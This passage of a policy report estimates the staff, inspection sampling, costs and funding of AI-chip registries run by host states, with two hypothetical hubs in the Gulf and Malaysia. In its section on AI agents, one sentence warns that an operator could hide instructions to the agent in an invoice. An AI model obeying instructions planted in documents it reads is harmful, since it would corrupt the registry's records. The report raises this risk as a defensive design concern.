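Finally, the ministry should check the operator's report against the seller's shipment records. It could require sellers and importers to send it the notices of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership that CNAS (2025) proposed for BIS. This check works less well for the AI chips that Google and Amazon design themselves and install in their own data centers, so the ministry would have to use customs declarations for those chips.

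### Different rules for different operators

Hyperscalers have the best records and are the least likely to smuggle, since they have far more to lose than a few thousand chips are worth. They are also the hardest for a small ministry to question. Their inventory systems are global, and the local manager may not be able to extract the country's records without permission from headquarters. A ministry should agree on a reporting format with headquarters once, then collect a file every quarter, along with copies of any shipment reports to BIS, and make one or two surprise counts a year.

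A small local operator may keep its inventory in a spreadsheet that only one employee understands. Fleet Intelligence is free and would give such a company better records than it could afford to build itself. The ministry can also count every chip, which would remove any doubt about whether a sample was representative. Two inspectors could probably scan 95 servers, or 760 chips, in a day, and this would cost less than an annual audit.

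Companies that rent a whole hall to one customer need the strictest rules, because the tenant often owns the servers and controls the software on them. Amazon's inventory covers the equipment Amazon owns. A landlord's inventory is likely to be similar, so an honest landlord could report its whole inventory and list no chips. A tenant that installs Nvidia's program can also remove it.

The ministry should therefore make the owner of the servers responsible for reporting the chips, and the landlord responsible for reporting every tenant and every delivery or removal at the loading dock. It would then have two accounts from companies with different interests. The landlord's electricity meter provides a rough check on both. If a tenant removed a third of the chips from a hall of 10,000, the load would fall by several megawatts. Removing 250 chips would reduce it by only half a megawatt, which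 an ordinary change in workload could hide.

Landlords will object that their leases do not let them admit inspectors to a tenant's hall. The ministry could make it a condition of the data center's permit that leases allow inspections, starting with new leases and renewals. It should mark halls under old leases as unverified in the registry until those leases expire.

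## Staff, skills and cost of a credible registry

A ministry that wants to open racks, question operators' logs and choose their auditors needs its own staff, probably a few dozen people rather than a few hundred. Published estimates for American chip inspection schemes range from under $1 million for a pilot to about $12 million a year for a worldwide programme. None covers a registry run by a host state. Such a registry would cover fewer chips but need its own lawyers, database and company researchers.

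### Published estimates

*How to Enforce The Chip Ban* (Schneider, Fist and Heim, 2023) estimates that checking 5,000 randomly chosen chips a year would cost under $5 million and make BIS more than 90 percent confident that nobody was smuggling chips to China on the scale of a supercomputer. Three months later, the CNAS working paper, which Fist co-wrote, raised the cost estimate to between $10 million and $12 million.

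Salaries account for most of the CNAS figure. It assumes three people at headquarters and one in each of 30 American commercial offices abroad, at $300,000 each with overheads:

33 × $300,000 = $9.9 million

Spare chips to lend to owners would cost another $800,000 a year, and cameras and scanners would cost $120,000. Each check would add only $200, because the owner would post the chip to the nearest office, where an official could examine it in less than ten minutes. In total, 500 checks a year would cost $10.9 million, or about $22,000 each, while 5,000 would cost $11.8 million, or about $2,400 each. CNAS thought the same staff could handle 30,000 checks a year, but at $200 a check that would bring the total to nearly $17 million, well above its published range.

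A host state could do this work from one building, without the thirty offices that make sense for an agency that has to reach the whole world.

Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* proposes moving most of the cost to the private sector by having importers hire inspection firms accredited by BIS. About 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, if inspectors visited larger sites more often. The estimated cost is $2.5 million a year, or 0.005 percent of the chips' purchase price, which implies about $3,000 per inspection and a chip price of $50,000. A fee of $3,000 would probably cover a short visit by a local auditor, but not by one who has to fly in. BIS would also need 6 to 14 people to supervise the firms.

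The US Congressional Budget Office estimates in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that the bill would require ten more employees at the Bureau of Industry and Security, at an average of $240,000 each, and would cost $12 million from 2026 to 2031. The employees would write rules, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and report to Congress, but the estimate does not cover inspections.

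Checking chips' locations by timing their signals would need a network of servers. Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate that the network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which chipmakers would presumably pay. An earlier paper, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), roughly estimates that inspecting advanced AI chips would cost about as much as the IAEA's verification work, or less.

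### What comparable offices cost

The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office (ASNO) is probably about the right size for a chip registry. It had 30 staff in June 2024 and had spent A$7.9 million (about US$5.2 million) over the previous year, including A$4.7 million on salaries. It keeps the national nuclear accounts and tracks Australian uranium abroad under 25 agreements, using a purpose-built database. It also handles Australia's duties under the treaties on chemical weapons and nuclear tests, so only some of the 30 staff work on nuclear accounts.

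ASNO manages with so few people partly because others do much of the checking. Its own target was to visit at least ten permit holders in the year, but partner governments also send it regular reports, and the IAEA carries out inspections. A chip registry would not have this outside help. The Emirati regulator, FANR, is about eight times as large as ASNO, but much of its work concerns the safety of reactors and radiation sources.

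BIS costs far more per person. Its enforcement unit has 299 positions and $122 million for fiscal 2026, and in *FY27 BIS Budget* the agency's head, Kessler (2026), asked Congress for 669 positions and $301 million for the following year. Only 25 of its enforcement officials work abroad. The whole agency has $235 million for fiscal 2026, according to trade lawyer Olga Torres (2026) in *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. It is seeking $450 million and 1,077 positions for 2027, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. CSIS's *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security*, an older proposal, would have added 48 enforcement positions for $18.4 million a year.

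| Office or proposal | Positions | Yearly cost | Cost per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASNO, 2023–24 | 30 | $5.2 million | $170,000 |
| Extra BIS staff under the Chip Security Act | 10 | $2.4 million | $240,000 |
| CNAS inspection programme, 500 checks | 33 | $10.9 million | $331,000 |
| CSIS proposal for BIS enforcement | 48 | $18.4 million | $383,000 |
| BIS enforcement, fiscal 2026 | 299 | $122 million | $408,000 |
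| All of BIS, request for fiscal 2027 | 1,077 | $450 million | $418,000 |

The enforcement figures are high partly because they include criminal investigators, whom a registry would not need if it passed suspected crimes to the police. BIS is also a cautionary example for staff planning, because GAO found that it had not assessed its long-term staffing needs, although it had grown from 403 to 585 funded positions between fiscal 2013 and 2024.

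### The jobs

The staff and cost figures below are this report's own estimates for two hypothetical hubs. The Gulf hub has four giant sites with a million chips in total, about two years of imports under the Emirates' preliminary deal. The Malaysian hub has 120 data center projects and 300,000 AI chips.

Nobody knows how many AI chips Malaysia has. Its 1,400 megawatts of data center capacity could power at most 700,000. Ordinary computing uses more than 80 percent of data center power worldwide, according to a 2024 figure that Scher and Thiergart cite. If that share holds in Malaysia, the country has fewer than 140,000 AI chips. The true number is probably between 140,000 and 700,000, because so much of Malaysia's capacity is new and serves AI companies.

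| Job | Main tasks | Gulf hub | Malaysian hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law and management | Write rules and permit conditions, impose penalties, run the office | 3–5 | 4–6 |
| Registration desk | Check declarations, chase late ones, help small companies with the form | 3–5 | 5–10 |
| Database and its security | Run the software, decide who can see what, keep intruders out | 4–8 | 4–8 |
| Hardware inspection | Count chips, test that they work, look for altered labels | 4–6 | 4–16 |
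| Customs liaison | Compare customs declarations with the registry, ask for shipments to be held | 1–2 | 2–4 |
| Ownership analysis | Find out who owns the operators, tenants and customers | 2–4 | 4–10 |
| Audit | Choose and supervise operators' auditors, check the registry's own work | 1–2 | 2–4 |
| Total | | 18–32 | 25–58 |

Security staff and ownership analysts would be the hardest to find. Thieves or enemies could use the database to choose which buildings to rob or bomb, and protecting 300,000 entries takes about as many engineers as protecting a million. Ownership analysts have to read company filings in several languages. An analyst who cannot read Chinese will often be unable to trace ownership past a holding company in Hong Kong.

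Malaysia needs more analysts than the Gulf because small data centers are easier to hide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes data centers with the computing power of more than 100,000 H100s as hard to conceal. To find smaller ones, it suggests that authorities use chip distributors' sales records and interview technicians who know how to build data centers. Registration clerks can't do this investigative work alongside processing forms.

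Some of the staff a registry needs already work for the state. Customs could lend liaison officers, and a tax office usually has someone who can trace a shell company.

### How many chips to check

Inspectors don't have to look at every chip. If a site's list contains *N* chips and *d* of them are missing, the number to check for a 95 percent chance of picking at least one missing chip is about

*n* = *N* × (1 − 0.05^(1/*d*))

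The 0.05 in the formula means that the ministry is willing to accept a 5% risk of finding nothing. The IAEA uses the same formula to plan counts of nuclear items, and the formula in the CNAS paper gives almost identical results.

A one-gigawatt site may hold about 500,000 chips. The table assumes that a team of two checks 150 chips a day and that each chip is worth $40,000.

| Chips missing | Their value | Checks needed | Person-days |
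|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | $200 million | 300 | 4 |
| 500 | $20 million | 2,990 | 40 |
| 50 | $2 million | 29,080 | 390 |

Detecting a loss one-tenth the size takes about ten times the work, so a ministry has to decide how large a loss it can tolerate. Detecting the loss of 50 chips out of half a million is probably not worth more than a year of two people's time.

The rate of 150 a day is somewhat optimistic. It gives each inspector a little over six minutes per chip, including the walk to the next rack, whereas CNAS allowed up to ten minutes for a chip already on an official's desk. At ten minutes per chip, the team would manage 96 a day, and every job would take about one and a half times as long.

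The number of checks inspectors need depends mainly on the share of chips missing and very little on the size of the site. They need 291 checks if 50 chips are missing from a site with 5,000, and only slightly more if 5,000 are missing from a site with 500,000. This is a problem for Malaysia, where a hundred small sites could require almost a hundred times as many checks as one giant site.

The formula works only if the sample is random. Every chip on the list must be equally likely to be selected, and the operator must not learn which chips were selected until the inspectors arrive. If the inspectors let the manager choose which hall to check, the 95 percent figure no longer holds. The sample also can't reveal chips that were never on the list.

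Thieves may take whole racks, each of which can hold 72 of Nvidia's newer chips. Checking randomly drawn serial numbers still works, because the odds of detecting the theft are the same whether the missing chips stood together or apart. But 300 random chips will be in nearly 300 different racks, so tired inspectors will be tempted to pick four racks and check all 288 chips inside. If 1 percent of the racks are gone, they have about a 4 percent chance of picking a missing one. Checking one chip in each of 300 racks would be much better. Inspectors could also walk the halls with a floor plan, since an empty space is easy to see unless someone has filled it with dummies.

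Counting chips and reading their labels will not detect swapped serial numbers. Suppose a company sells 500 new chips and puts their labels on 500 broken old ones. The hall still contains the right number of chips and every label matches the list, so checking more labels would not help. Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening chips by serial number, then using the cryptographic key inside a powered-on chip to confirm its identity, a test that a broken chip with a new label would fail.

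The test takes longer and needs someone who knows servers, so a busy registry might run it on only a tenth of the sample. But if 5,000 of the 500,000 chips are fakes, 30 tests would have about a 74 percent chance of finding none. The registry should test the whole sample, even if this means fewer visits.

### The two hubs, costed

Avellar and Grunewald would have inspectors not only count chips but also study the inventory list, floor plan and shipping logs before each visit, photograph what they check and write a report. The estimate allows four person-days per visit for this work, and 180 working days a year per inspector after leave, training and office work.

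Each site in the Gulf hub has about 250,000 chips. If inspectors visit twice a year and look for a loss of 1 percent, each visit takes eight person-days and the four sites take 64 a year, which is less than half of one inspector's time. If they visit every quarter and look for a loss of 0.1 percent, the four sites take 704 person-days a year, or about four inspectors' time. The hub needs at least four inspectors in either case, because two teams should sometimes count two sites on the same morning so that an operator can't drive servers from one to the other between counts.

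In the Malaysian hub, a site has 2,500 AI chips on average. If about 50 are missing, a team that checks 150 in a one-day visit has a 95 percent chance of discovering the loss. Each visit takes six person-days, including preparation. Visiting 120 sites takes four inspectors if the visits are yearly and 16 if they are quarterly. Some sites will turn out to have no AI chips, but inspectors have to visit each site at least once to find out.

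Malaysia could also ask owners to send in chips, as CNAS proposed for BIS. A random sample of about 300 chips from the whole country would be enough to find out whether 1 percent of the 300,000 declared chips are missing. At $200 a check, that would cost $60,000. Avellar and Grunewald would give owners 24 to 48 hours, too little time to fetch a chip from abroad. This is by far the cheapest test, and Malaysia should try it early. However, it cannot show who is using the chips, and in the newest servers several chips share one board, so an owner might have to send the whole board.

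| | Gulf hub | Malaysian hub |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 18–32 | 25–58 |
| Average cost per person | $150,000–300,000 | $40,000–80,000 |
| All staff | $2.7–9.6 million | $1.0–4.6 million |
| Software, hosting and security services | $1–3 million | $1–3 million |
| Outside experts, travel and equipment | $0.5–2 million | $0.5–2 million |
| Total per year | $4.2–14.6 million | $2.5–9.6 million |
| Per chip per year | $4–15 | $8–32 |

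Setting up either registry might cost another $2 million to $5 million for drafting the law, building the database, training and the first count. The figures exclude operators' compliance costs and the cost of any special arrangements for military sites.

Pay is the main uncertainty in the Gulf. The lower pay figure is slightly below ASNO's cost per position, and the upper one is what CNAS assumed for American officials. A Gulf registry that recruits most of its specialists abroad will be near the top of the range. In Malaysia, more than half of the total goes to software, security and outside experts, which cost about the same in Kuala Lumpur as in Abu Dhabi. Moving from yearly to quarterly visits adds 12 inspectors in Malaysia but only $0.5 million to $1 million. Malaysia might still struggle to hire them, since even the lower salary assumption is generous for its civil service.

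The number of chips hardly affects the cost of inspections. If the Gulf sites doubled in size, a search for a 1 percent loss would still take about 300 checks at each. More chips mean more replacements to record, but estimates of the failure rate differ greatly. CNAS based its 5 percent a year on Nvidia's specifications and older hardware. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced only about 0.45 percent a year. At these rates, a million chips would need between 4,500 and 50,000 replacements a year.

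The rate also determines how many chips an operator can report as out for repair before the number looks suspicious. At 0.45 percent, the imaginary data center with 44,600 chips would have only about 23 out for repair at any time, rather than 258, and an operator who reported 250 would need to explain the excess. Data from one supercomputing center is weak evidence for commercial sites that run their chips harder, so a registry should calculate the rate from its own first year of returns.

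### What AI agents could take over

The staff figures assume that people do most of the checking with ordinary software. AI agents of late 2026 could do much of it instead. Avellar and Grunewald propose an online platform where language models would review export documents. A registry could use the same method for invoices, customs entries and lists of serial numbers.

Suppose operators in the Gulf hub declare a million chips and 2 percent of the entries don't match the sellers' records. At 15 minutes per entry, checking those 20,000 entries would take one clerk 5,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work. Most of the mismatches will have ordinary causes, such as a mistyped digit or a server that arrived under the distributor's name. AI agents could find these causes in a few days, draft questions to the operators, and leave the clerks a few hundred cases that remain unexplained.

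Agents could also do the first search of company registers in several languages, watch for overdue returns and write much of the database software. In the Malaysian hub, this might save six staff at the registration desk and five in ownership analysis at the top of the range. Those 11 staff would cost about $0.9 million at $80,000 each, less than a tenth of the total, and the cost of running the agents would reduce the saving. Speed is a better reason to use agents, because a registry that takes three years to clear its first declarations will always be out of date.

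People still have to enter the building, open the rack and notice when their guide's answers seem scripted. They also have to decide whether to accuse a company, defend that decision in court and handle political pressure when the company belongs to the ruler's family. An official should sign every finding that could lead to a penalty.

Agents also bring risks. A dishonest operator can hide instructions to the agent in an invoice, so an agent that reads outside documents should not be able to change registry entries. The ministry should also check where its agents run. If it rents them from a cloud company on its inspection list, that company's servers will process the inspectors' questions before the inspection.

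### Who could pay

At $40,000 each, the Gulf hub's chips are worth $40 billion and the Malaysian hub's $12 billion. A registry's annual cost would be 0.01 to 0.04 percent of that value in the Gulf and 0.02 to 0.08 percent in Malaysia. A lower chip price would not change these percentages much. A set of 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in mid-2025, or about $31,000 per chip, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

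Comparing the registry's cost with the value of the chips makes the registry look a little better than it should, because the ministry that pays for it doesn't own the chips. The host state risks losing future supply. If the United States stopped sales to Malaysia because nobody there could account for the chips, one cancelled data center would probably cost the country more than the registry would in ten years.

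Fees are the most natural source of funding. Even at the top of the range, a fee of $32 a chip would cover the Malaysian registry's costs, and a small operator with 760 chips would pay about $24,000 a year. Australia has a similar charge on uranium producers and publishes a statement of the costs behind it. In November 2023 it set the charge at about 15 Australian cents per kilogram, down from almost 19. But the money goes into general revenue rather than to ASNO, so the charge does not protect the office from budget cuts. A chip registry would be safer from cuts if the law let it keep its fees.

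The fee should be charged yearly rather than at import, because income from an import fee would collapse when the building boom ends, and the chips would still need counting. A yearly fee per chip does give operators a small reason to declare fewer chips than they have. A ministry could avoid this by basing the fee on the size of the site's electricity connection, but operators of ordinary data centers would then complain about paying for a registry of chips they don't own.

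The state should pay for the registry at the start, before there are any registered chips to charge for. A Gulf government could easily fund all of it permanently, but an office that depends on a yearly grant is easier to silence. Fines are a poor substitute. Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports that the US commerce secretary told Congress new enforcement agents would pay for themselves through fines. BIS's penalties did rise from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, by Kessler's figures, but income that varies this much can't cover salaries, and it would dry up if everyone obeyed the rules.

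Donors could pay for training, legal drafting and perhaps the first database, but they are unlikely to cover the running costs. INSEP, the American nuclear safeguards programme for foreign partners, cost $14.1 million in total in fiscal 2022, about as much as the most expensive version of one Gulf registry.

The US government and chipmakers have the most to gain from a reliable count, and both could contribute. The government could supply shipment data for free, which would save the registry much of the work of tracing chips. Chipmakers could pay for location checks and for equipment to test whether chips are genuine. It would be harder to defend Nvidia paying inspectors' salaries, given its conflict of interest. Under Grunewald's scheme, importers would pay the auditors directly, which keeps the cost off the public budget, but the ministry should still choose the audit firm.
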